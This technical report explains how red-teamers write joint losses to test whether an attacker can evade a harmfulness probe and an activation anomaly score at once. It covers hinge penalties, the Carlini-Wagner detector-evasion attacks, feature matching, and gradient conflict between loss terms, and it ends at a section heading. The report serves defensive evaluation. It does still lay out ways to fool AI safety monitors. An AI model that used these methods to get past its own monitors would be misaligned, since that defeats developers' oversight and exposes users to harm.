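# Joint losses for testing a harmfulness probe and an activation anomaly score together

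## What are a harmfulness probe, an activation anomaly score and a joint loss?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through many successive layers, and turns the result back into text. The companies that run these models train them to refuse requests they should not answer, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. This usually works, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model answers it anyway. So the companies also add monitors to catch these requests. Some monitors are separate language models that read the conversation, while others are far smaller and read the numbers inside the first model as it runs.

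Researchers build the small monitors in two main ways. A *harmfulness probe* is a small classifier trained on requests or answers labelled harmful or harmless. An *activation anomaly score* measures how far the model's activations lie from those that ordinary inputs produce, and researchers can fit it without examples of attacks. A developer may well run both. A tester can measure how well the pair withstands an attacker who knows about it by using an optimiser, a program that adjusts an input step by step to make some quantity as small as possible. That quantity is a *joint loss*, a single function that combines the attacker's goal with a term for each detector.

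### Activations and the harmfulness probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, and this list is the token's activation at that layer. Mathematically it is a vector, h, with d entries, where d often runs to a few thousand. It helps to picture h as a point in a space with d axes. If harmful requests mostly land on one side of that space, a flat boundary will separate them from the rest, and a linear probe is just such a boundary. Its score is

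s(h) = w · h + b

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each entry of h. The product w · h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts this sum up or down. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor flags the input. Many probes also pass the score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as a probability.

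A request has many tokens, but the monitor has to give one verdict, so it combines the token scores. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w · h over all the tokens, using activations from a middle layer of the model.

Training sets the probe's weights by reducing a loss, a function that returns a single number for how poor a result is by some standard. Probes usually use binary cross-entropy. If the probe gives a harmful example probability p of being harmful, the loss on that example is −log p. This is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and rises to about 2.3 when the probe is confidently wrong and p is 0.1. The gradient of the loss contains a slope for each adjustable number, which is how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Gradient descent moves each number a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes,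 and repeats. This changes only w and b and leaves the language model as it was.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained this way at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts, following a set of rules about what to permit, and the researchers then varied them with translations, ciphers and known jailbreak templates. A probe learns what counts as harmful only from training examples like these.

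### The activation anomaly score

An anomaly score starts from the other end. Its makers collect activations from ordinary inputs only, describe the cloud of points they form, and flag whatever lies too far outside it. Plain distance from the centre is a poor measure of "too far", because the cloud is usually long in some directions and thin in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With μ for the mean of the ordinary activations and Σ for their covariance matrix (a table that records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together), it is

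D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In two or more dimensions, Σ⁻¹ also accounts for correlations between the dimensions.

So take two coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary inputs, and let their correlation be 0.9: when one is high, the other nearly always is too. Now consider the activation (1.5, −1.5). Neither coordinate is remarkable taken alone, since about 13% of ordinary inputs lie at least that far from the mean on any one axis. The combination is very odd all the same, because these coordinates hardly ever go in opposite directions. For two such coordinates x and y with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

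D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

and gives (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, so D is about 6.7. The point (1.5, 1.5) lies exactly as far from the centre by ruler, and its D is only about 1.5. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), a threshold at D = 3.03 flags 1% of ordinary inputs, while roughly one ordinary input in six billion would reach 6.7. With thousands of coordinates the arithmetic is the same, though the flat picture becomes a less trustworthy guide.

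Among neural networks, the score was first applied to image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a mean for each class of image, a single covariance shared by all classes, and the distance from a new image to the nearest class mean. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. On one pairing of datasets, it detected 90.9% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. It also detected 95.8% of the images that one well-known attack had altered to fool the classifier, up from the previous best of 82.9%.

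Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. For instance, *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the Mahalanobis distance between a model's activations and a harmless reference set while the model writes its answer. A detector that uses this distance can still be supervised. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) measures Mahalanobis distances to a safe mean and an unsafe mean, and estimating the unsafe mean requires labelled unsafe prompts. In this report's usage, that method is closer to a probe, because an activation anomaly score is built without examples of attacks.

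### Why a defender would want both

Suppose the defender in the two-dimensional example also has a probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −4.5, which flags any positive score. The probe, too, flags about 1% of ordinary inputs. Four activations show how the two detectors differ.

| Activation | Probe score s | Distance D | Probe (flags above 0) | Anomaly score (flags above 3.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0.5 | quiet | quiet |
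| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 2.6 | flags | quiet |
| (1.5, −1.5) | −4.5 | 6.7 | quiet | flags |
| (4, 4) | 3.5 | 4.1 | flags | flags |

The probe responds to movement of the activation along one direction, learned from labelled examples, while the anomaly score responds to movement in any direction that is unusual for ordinary inputs. The probe is therefore needed to catch a harmful request that looks statistically normal. A new attack that nobody has labelled may not move the activation along the probe's direction but still move it somewhere unusual, which the anomaly score can detect.

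The evidence for that last possibility is mixed. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that labels rarely cover all the unsafe inputs a deployed model will meet, since new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm keep appearing. They fitted several anomaly scores to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models, and compared them with a supervised linear probe on harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99, and the Mahalanobis distance, one of the anomaly scores, between 0.76 and 0.91.

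The gap looks larger when the false alarm rate is fixed. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of safe inputs, the probe caught 88% to 96% of unsafe ones and the Mahalanobis distance caught 26% to 64%. Unlike the anomaly score, the probe was trained with unsafe labels, and the researchers present its performance as a ceiling. The comparison measures how much worse the anomaly score does on known kinds of harm, but not how much it helps with unknown kinds, which is the reason for using it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a detector that needs no jailbreak examples, with a mean AUROC of 0.94 across ten attacks on one older model, Llama2-7B.

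An anomaly score can also mistake unfamiliar harmless text for harmful text. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that their safe examples had not included, the AUROC of one of their detectors fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. They reversed most of the drop by recalibrating on 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, but this requires a few labelled attacks, which an anomaly score otherwise doesn't need.

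Probes can mistake sensitive vocabulary for harmful intent. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace many false alarms to a handful of sensitive technical terms in harmless scientific conversations. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of an independent set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. So neither detector is good enough for a defender to drop the other.

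### One alarm or two

The two detectors can disagree about an input, so the system needs a rule for when to block it. An OR rule blocks the input if either detector flags it, and an AND rule blocks it only if both do.

Against an OR rule, an attacker has to keep both detectors below their thresholds at once. In the two-dimensional example, that means landing inside the ellipse D ≤ 3.03 and on the low side of the probe's line. Against an AND rule, the attacker only has to keep one detector below its threshold, and will naturally pick the easier one. The points (2.5, 2.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both get through an AND rule, but an OR rule stops both. A joint loss is therefore a tool for testing OR rules, since an attacker doesn't need one to beat an AND rule.

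The OR rule wrongly flags more inputs from ordinary users than the AND rule does. In the example, each detector alone wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary inputs. Combined by OR they flag about 1.8%, and combined by AND about 0.3%. A defender who switches from AND to OR and wants no more false alarms than before has to make both detectors less sensitive, which makes them somewhat easier to evade.

Real systems often contain an AND rule that is easy to overlook. To save money, developers run a cheap detector first and call an expensive one only on the inputs that the first flags, so the system blocks only what both flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied this arrangement with a probe in front of a large classifier. They found that the two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the classifier alone, probably because the two made different mistakes. They warned that the gain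 might vanish if attackers learned to avoid triggering the probe.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds on the probe's score. It blocks requests that score very high, lets through those that score very low, and has a language model judge only the ones in between. An attacker who gets the probe's score low enough therefore doesn't have to fool the language model as well.

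In Anthropic's more recent system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe selects which exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with an external classifier's using weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A very low score from one detector can offset a fairly high one from the other, so the combination is neither an AND rule nor an OR rule. Over time, though, the system follows an OR rule, because it can raise a flag at any point while the model is writing, and an attacker has to avoid a flag from beginning to end.

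### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker can use gradient descent, the same method that trained the probe, against these detectors. The attack changes the input instead of the weights, and it reduces a different loss, one that is low when the attacker succeeds. The probe score and the Mahalanobis distance both change smoothly with h, so each provides a gradient.

Lee and colleagues used such a gradient to improve detection. Before scoring an image, they shifted its pixels by a small step in the direction that made the image look more ordinary, which is also the direction an attacker would want. The shift affected familiar images differently from unfamiliar ones, and in one test it raised the share of unfamiliar images they caught from 54.5% to 92.3%.

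How much a test like this proves depends on what the tester lets the attacker know. An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defence, perhaps only that a probe exists. With white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the detectors, including w, b, μ, Σ and the thresholds, and can compute every gradient exactly. Few real attackers have this much access, but testers grant it because a defence that survives it does not depend on secrecy.

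It also depends on what the attacker may change. The threat model is the tester's statement of what the attacker can do, and the perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that it allows. For images, the budget is typically a cap on how far any pixel may move. Without a cap the test would be meaningless, because the attacker could turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, and the classifier would be right to label it a dog. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change.

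Researchers then report the result as two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the forbidden outcome without any detector flagging them, so an attempt fails if it gets a useless answer or is flagged. Neither rate means much without the other. A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero, but no company could use it. This is why He and colleagues fix the false-positive rate at 1% before they compare detectors.

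### Probes in use in 2025 and 2026

Probes became attractive because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per entry. In the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the best linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, because averaging over a long text dilutes a small amount of dangerous content. Taking the highest value of a running average mostly fixed this. Using that probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation needed for monitoring more than tenfold, with little loss in accuracy.

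The researchers' main caveat, which matters more than any of these figures, is that they did not test adaptive attacks. Some of their test prompts came from human red-teamers (people whom a company asks to attack its own system), but those people were attacking other Claude models and had no knowledge of the probes or access to them. The researchers add that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

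A probe can miss many attacks even when they aren't designed to evade it. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Their averaging linear probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts and 70% of attacks that used published jailbreaks. Their preferred design, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3% and 2%, respectively. It still missed 42% of the harmful requests that a language model had automatically disguised. They report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

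Anthropic has reported the strongest results for a deployed system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their probe and classifier silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That is a hundredth of the 5% false-positive rate in the comparison of anomaly scores above, which gives an idea of how strict a working threshold has to be. Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts on the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. The mistakes of the probe and an external classifier also overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, which is some support for combining different kinds of detectors.

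NeuralTrust, a security company, reports from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read activations and pause the output while a separate check determines whether to block it. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares harm monitors with the simplest available signal, whether the model refuses, and finds that the monitors perform no better at the same false alarm rate.

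The systems from Google and Anthropic pair a probe with a classifier that reads text. If a probe is paired with an activation anomaly score instead, both detectors read the same activations, so an attacker who can steer those activations can change the inputs to both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that such steering is hard, and much harder than manipulating a model's final output. Red-teamers who type prompts can give that claim some support, but an optimiser with white-box access and a joint loss would test it far more severely. None of the results above comes from such a test.

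## How are several goals written as one loss?

To get past both a harmfulness probe and an activation anomaly score, an attacker needs an input that meets three conditions: the model produces the forbidden outcome, the probe's score stays at or below its threshold, and the anomaly score stays at or below its own. Gradient descent reduces a single number, the loss, so the tester has to combine the three conditions into one loss without changing what counts as success, which is easy to get wrong.

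### From constraints to penalties

Suppose a(x) measures how far an input x is from producing the forbidden outcome, on a scale where a(x) ≤ 0 exactly when x produces it. Let s(x) be the probe's score on the activation that x causes, with threshold τ, and let D(x) be the Mahalanobis distance of that activation, with threshold T. The tester then searches within the perturbation budget for an input with

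a(x) ≤ 0, s(x) ≤ τ and D(x) ≤ T

This is the constrained form of the problem. It states the goal exactly but gives an optimiser nothing to follow, since an input that narrowly misses a condition counts the same as one that misses it by a mile. The penalised form measures each miss and adds them up:

L(x) = max(a(x), 0) + λ₁ · max(s(x) − τ, 0) + λ₂ · max(D(x) − T, 0)

The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each detector counts relative to the attacker's own goal. Each detector contributes a hinge term, which grows with the excess when the score is over its threshold and is zero otherwise. L is therefore never negative, and it equals zero exactly when all three conditions hold.

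The two-dimensional example from the previous section has τ = 0 and T = 3.03. With both weights set to 1 and the attacker's own goal left aside, its four activations give these values:

| Activation | Probe's hinge term | Anomaly score's hinge term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| (4, 4) | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

At (2.5, 2.5) only the probe's term has a slope, so gradient descent lowers the probe's score and D has no effect on the step. If a step carried the activation outside the permitted ellipse, the anomaly score's term would become nonzero and push it back. The sums mean little because a probe's score and a distance in standard deviations have different units, which makes a weight of 1 arbitrary. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun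 and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem of choosing weights by taking each step on one objective or the other instead of on their sum.

That leaves the perturbation budget. Some testers fix it in advance, and after every step they move the input back to the nearest point that the budget allows. Others set no limit, add the size of the change to the loss as one more quantity to reduce, and report how large the change had to be. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, takes the latter course with image classifiers. The task there is to find the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give it a chosen wrong label, t. The attack minimises

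‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the straight-line distance between them, with each pixel treated as a coordinate from 0 to 1. Changing only one grey-scale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The function ℓ is at or below zero exactly when the classifier gives the label t, and c is a penalty weight. For some value of c, minimizing this sum also solves the constrained problem, but the formula doesn't give that value.

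Many functions satisfy the definition of ℓ, and the paper compares seven of them on 1,000 attack problems. Two use the same formula, a hinge on the gap between the best rival class and the target class, but apply it to different scores. One uses the logits, the raw class scores from the classifier's last layer, and the other uses the probabilities that softmax computes from them. When the target was a random wrong label, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on the method used to keep pixel values in range.

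The reason is the shape of the softmax function. If there are only two classes and the target's logit is 14 below its rival's, the target's probability is less than one in a million, and raising its logit by 1 adds about 0.0000014. When the two logits are equal, the same rise lifts the probability from 0.5 to 0.73. A weight c large enough to start changing the image is therefore far too large soon afterwards, when the term for reaching the target label far outweighs the penalty on the size of the change. For one loss built on probabilities, the paper reports an average slope of about one in a million at the original image and one half at the nearest successful one, so no fixed weight suits both. With a loss built on logits, each unit rise in the target's logit has the same effect on the loss throughout, so one weight can work from start to finish.

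### A hinge term for an anomaly score

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, turned this attack on ten published methods for detecting altered images. One of the ten is an activation anomaly score. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, had proposed measuring how crowded the neighbourhood of an image's activation is, using the last hidden layer of the classifier:

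KDE(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

KDE stands for kernel density estimate. The sum runs over the n training images xᵢ that have the label the classifier gave x, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The estimate is high when the activation is close to those of many of these images and near zero when it is far from all of them. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that ordinary activations follow a single Gaussian distribution. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an altered image leaves the region of its original class and moves towards the region of its new label, but doesn't quite reach it. They saw this happen when they tracked a few handwritten digits through an attack. The detector flags an image when its density falls below a threshold.

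To evade it, Carlini and Wagner kept their loss and added one hinge term:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0)

Low density is suspicious, so the minus sign makes −log KDE rise, like D, as an activation becomes more unusual. Taking the logarithm solves the same problem as using logits. If one training activation is much closer than all the others, −log KDE is roughly the squared distance to it divided by σ², plus a constant. At a distance of 5σ, that training activation contributes exp(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹, to the sum, and a small step changes this number by very little. Its negative logarithm is 25, which falls noticeably with each step towards the training activation.

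They set ε to the median of −log KDE on the training set, so the term reaches zero only when the altered image's density is at least as high as that of half the training images. Evasion requires less than this, because a detector with its threshold at the median would wrongly flag about half of all ordinary images, and any usable threshold must therefore allow much lower densities. The attack ends with a wide margin, and part of the extra change it makes to the image may be due to that margin.

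The search ran in two phases. The first phase ignored the detector and solved the original problem, which gave an image with the wrong label that the detector would typically flag. The second phase started from that image and minimised the full loss until the detector no longer flagged it. The split allowed one value of c for reaching the label and another for evading the detector. To save computation, the search used a density estimate from 100 random training images instead of all of them.

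The attack still worked against the detector on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. But the detector nearly doubled the mean distortion (the average distance between the original and altered images), from 2.05 to 3.81. A distance of 2.05 equals about four of a picture's 784 pixels turned completely from black to white, and 3.81 equals about 14 or 15. At 3.81, a person begins to notice something wrong with the image.

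The density estimate gave no such protection on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In 80% of cases, an altered image made without trying to evade the detector had a higher density than the original test image, so a joint loss was unnecessary. The attack on MNIST also did not require full white-box access. It still succeeded with the same distortion when the defender built the density estimate from 95% of the training images and the attacker built another from the remaining 5%.

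### The detector as an extra class

A joint loss doesn't need a separate term for the detector. Gong, Wang and Ku had trained a second neural network to tell ordinary images from altered ones, and it caught 98% of the attacks on MNIST when the attacker took no account of it. Carlini and Wagner evaded it by merging the classifier and the detector into one imaginary classifier, G, with one class more than the original. The original has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N. The detector has a single logit, Z_D, which is positive when it judges an image to be an attack. G copies the first N logits and adds

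G_{N+1} = (Z_D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

If the largest logit among the original classes is positive, the extra class has a higher logit than all of them exactly when Z_D is positive. Suppose three classes have logits 6, 5 and 3, and the attacker wants the first. If Z_D is 0.4, the extra class gets 1.4 × 6 = 8.4, the highest logit, so G outputs "attack". If the attacker lowers Z_D to −0.2, the extra class gets 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and G outputs the first class.

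The attacker can now run the ordinary attack on G. The loss is the largest logit among the other classes, which now include the detector, minus the target's logit. With Z_D at 0.4, the detector's logit is the largest of these, and the loss is 8.4 − 6 = 2.4. With Z_D at −0.2, the second class has the largest, and the loss is 5 − 6 = −1, so both conditions hold. This loss needs no weight between the label and the detector, although c still balances both against the size of the change. A sum of hinge terms pushes on every violated condition at once, but here the search targets only the worst one at each step, because only the largest of the other logits contributes to the slope. The same method could cover two detectors by giving each its own extra class.

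Carlini and Wagner built G from logits so that it would be mostly linear. They also tried the same construction on a detector that measures how much a classifier's probabilities vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks, which they traced to the use of probabilities instead of logits. Attacks using a different loss, averaged over many random versions of the network, succeeded 98% of the time.

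The attack on G always succeeded against Gong's detector. The mean distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 2.31, or 13%, compared with a rise of 86% for the density score on the same images. The researchers then used G against a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads a classifier's inner layers and learns from labelled examples of attacks. It is the closest detector in the study to a harmfulness probe. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and people still could not tell the altered photographs from the originals. However, this detector was not strong even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The best version the researchers could train caught 81% of those altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones.

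On MNIST, the anomaly score hindered the attacker more than the supervised detector did, but on CIFAR-10 it was useless. The loss in each experiment covers one outcome and one detector, so none of them tests a supervised detector and an anomaly score together. The experiments show that this way of writing the loss works, but not how much harder the attack would be against both detectors.

### When a lower loss is not a better attack

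A joint loss also has to be consistent. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They examined 13 defences whose designers had nearly all tried adaptive attacks, and found that many of those attacks used an inconsistent loss. This is a separate problem from being hard to optimise, because even the input that minimises an inconsistent loss may fail as an attack.

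A tester who wants both the probe's score s and the distance D to be low might drop the hinges and minimise s + D. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (0.5, 0.5) gets past both detectors, and its loss is −3.5 + 0.5 = −3.0. The activation (−4, −4) has a probe score of −12.5 and a distance of 4.1, so its loss is lower, at −8.4, even though the anomaly score flags it. Each time both coordinates drop by 1 more, the probe's score falls by 2 and D rises by only 1.03, so the loss falls without limit as the activation moves further from ordinary ones. A better optimiser is therefore more certain to produce an activation that the anomaly score flags. The tester might then wrongly report that the detectors held up well, even though (0.5, 0.5) gets past both.

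Hinge terms prevent this because a probe score of −12.5 lowers the loss no more than a score of −0.1 does. With hinges, the loss is 0 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.1 at (−4, −4), so it ranks the two points correctly.

One published defence, for example, has a separate detector for each class of image. It gives an image the label whose detector scores highest, and rejects the image if even that score is low. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, pushing its score above all the others before raising it further. At a 5% false-positive rate, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%. Some of that drop may come from trying every wrong class in turn, so the figures don't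 isolate the effect of consistency.

An inconsistent loss can also succeed. Another of the 13 defences takes a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since an attacker needs only two votes and the average also rewards effort spent on the third. The attack still cut the defence's accuracy to 1.5%. A successful attack counts whatever loss it used, but consistency matters when an attack fails, because the tester then has to decide whether the detector withstood the attack or the loss was at fault.

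### Feature matching

Each penalty added to a loss gives the attacker another weight or sign to get wrong. The designers of one two-test detector attacked it with a loss that summed four terms, only one of them weighted, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four together. They often preferred methods with a single target, such as feature matching, in which the attacker picks an ordinary input that already passes the detectors and moves the attack's internal features towards that input's.

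The method comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took a source image and a guide image from a different class, and looked for an altered source that minimised

‖h(x′) − h(x_guide)‖²

while no pixel moved by more than a small amount, usually 10 steps on a scale of 255. At a late layer of their main network, this closed about 88% of the distance between the source's activation and the guide's, although a viewer could see no trace of the guide in the picture. The loss never mentions a label. Even so, in 100 random pairs the classifier never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 it gave the guide's.

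They then tested whether the matched activations were outliers, which is what an activation anomaly score is meant to detect. They fitted a Gaussian to some of the guide's nearest neighbours, centred it on the guide, and compared how probable other activations were under it. For a Gaussian, the logarithm of a point's density relative to the centre is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so this was in effect a local version of the score D. The matched activations looked much like those of nearby natural images, while activations from an attack that aimed only at a wrong label fitted much less well. The method failed on some low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, where the researchers had to loosen the limit on pixel changes until traces of the guide showed through.

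One target can replace several penalties because a probe's score and D are both functions of the activation. If two inputs have exactly the same activation at some layer, any detector that reads that layer must return the same score for both. So must any detector that reads a later layer, because the network computes later layers from this one. This holds even for detectors the attacker doesn't know about, but not for a detector that reads the pixels or an earlier layer. In an image classifier, matching the activation also produces the forbidden outcome, because the network computes the label from that activation. In a language model it usually doesn't, because activations that match those of a harmless request tend to produce a harmless answer.

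In practice the match is never exact, and the remaining error matters more in some directions than in others. The ordinary activations in the two-dimensional example have a standard deviation of about 1.38 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.32 along (1, −1). Suppose the guide lies at the centre of the cloud and the attack ends up a distance of 1 away from it. The matching loss is 1 whatever the direction of the error, but D is 0.7 if the error lies along (1, 1), which is too low to be flagged, and 3.2 if it lies along (1, −1), which is high enough. Plain feature matching is therefore not perfectly consistent against a Mahalanobis detector, and the attacker needs either a very close match or a guide that is well within the detection threshold in every direction.

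Tramèr and colleagues used the method against "The Odds are Odd", a detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. It flags the image if the noise changes the predicted class's lead over other classes by more than normal. Common attacks fail this test in two opposite ways. Some push the image until the classifier is abnormally confident, and noise then reduces an unusually large lead. Others stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between classes that noise often changes the label back. A successful attack must produce an image that the classifier labels with normal confidence and that has normal resistance to noise.

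A natural image of another class already has both properties, so the attack matched the logits of such an image. It used CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The detector's designers had claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks in this setting. Every matched image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. The version with ten kinds did worse because it runs more tests and flags an image if any of them fires, so each test has to be less sensitive.

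The detector still caught some attacks because they had matched the logits of the clean image, while the detector also uses the logits after noise is added. So the researchers matched the guide's logits on average over many random draws of noise. The classifier was still wrong every time, and detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags ordinary images.

Their other case is a much more complicated defence that uses generative classifiers, which evaluate a label partly by how well they can reconstruct the image from it. The defence contains three networks, computes four scores for every class, samples at random, and has a detector that rejects unusual patterns of class probabilities. An attack on the classifier alone usually evaded the detector, which caught only 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. They then tried minimising the detector's score directly, but this was slow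 and did not work. They raised the success rate to 99% by making one network's output on the altered image match its output on an ordinary image of another class.

A simpler loss was enough for the attack on CIFAR-10. There, the defence first passes every image through a standard feature extractor, then computes all its scores from the extractor's output. Matching the features at that point meant that none of the later scores needed a term in the loss, and the attack succeeded every time. On MNIST the defence has no such extractor, and each altered image got through with a probability of about 90%. The defence's own randomness probably explains the failures, since it also misclassifies ordinary images about one time in ten.

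All of these attacks work because a tiny change to the pixels can move a normally trained network's features a long way. Adversarial training is meant to remove this weakness. An optimiser repeatedly looks for the small change to each image that does the most damage, and the network learns to label the changed image correctly. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried feature matching on networks trained in both ways. They could consistently get close to the guide's features while barely altering the source image on the normally trained network, but on the robustly trained one they had to allow changes much larger than those used in training.

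The training partly explains this resistance. A single linear layer computes the label from the features, so a network that keeps its label under small pixel changes must also limit how far those changes move the features that matter to the label. But the network also resisted changes much larger than those used in training, and Engstrom and colleagues suggest that two images may need to look alike for such a network to give them similar features. When they removed the limit on the size of the change, the altered image came to resemble the guide. The guide's label is then correct for the altered image, so matching the guide's features is no longer a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect their logit matching to fail against "The Odds are Odd" on a robustly trained classifier, but they left that combination for others to test.

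## How are the terms weighted, and what happens when their gradients conflict?

The joint loss has a penalty weight for each detector, λ₁ and λ₂, and the examples so far set both to 1. Once every condition holds, the weights make no difference, because every hinge term is zero. Until then, gradient descent updates the input using a weighted sum of the terms' gradients, and the weights determine which gradient dominates. With poor weights, an attack can fail against detectors it could have evaded, and the tester may then overestimate how strong the detectors are.

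### One step, two goals

Suppose an attack has two goals, producing the forbidden outcome and not triggering the detector, and its input meets neither yet. The negative gradients of the two loss terms are a = (1, 0) for the first goal and b = (−0.8, 0.6) for the second, both of length 1. Each is the direction in which moving the input improves that goal fastest. A small step d improves the first goal by about a · d and the second by about b · d. Since a · b = −0.8, a small step along either vector alone sets the other goal back.

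A weighted sum takes the step a + λb, which changes the two goals by

a · (a + λb) = 1 − 0.8λ

b · (a + λb) = −0.8 + λ

The first number is positive only if λ is below 1.25, and the second only if λ is above 0.8, so the step helps both goals only when λ is between 0.8 and 1.25.

If the detector's score is in units 100 times smaller, b becomes 100 times longer, and the range of weights that work shrinks to 0.008–0.0125. A weight of 1, which worked before, now gives the step (−79, 60), which is almost entirely b and badly damages the first goal.

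The top of the range is only about 1.56 times the bottom, whatever the length of b. If b grows or shrinks by more than that factor during the search while a stays the same, no fixed weight can help both goals at the start and at the end. The slopes of Carlini and Wagner's probability-based losses changed by far more than that. The range narrows as the vectors become more opposed, and at a · b = −0.99 its top is only 2% above its bottom.

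In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied conflicting gradients in networks that learn several tasks at once. They call two gradients conflicting when they point more than 90 degrees apart, so that their inner product is negative. They argue that conflict alone does no harm, because a small enough step along the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. Conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less than its slope would suggest and harms the other task more. In their two-dimensional example, a standard optimiser reached the floor of a steep valley and stalled there.

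### Fixing, searching for and rescaling the weights

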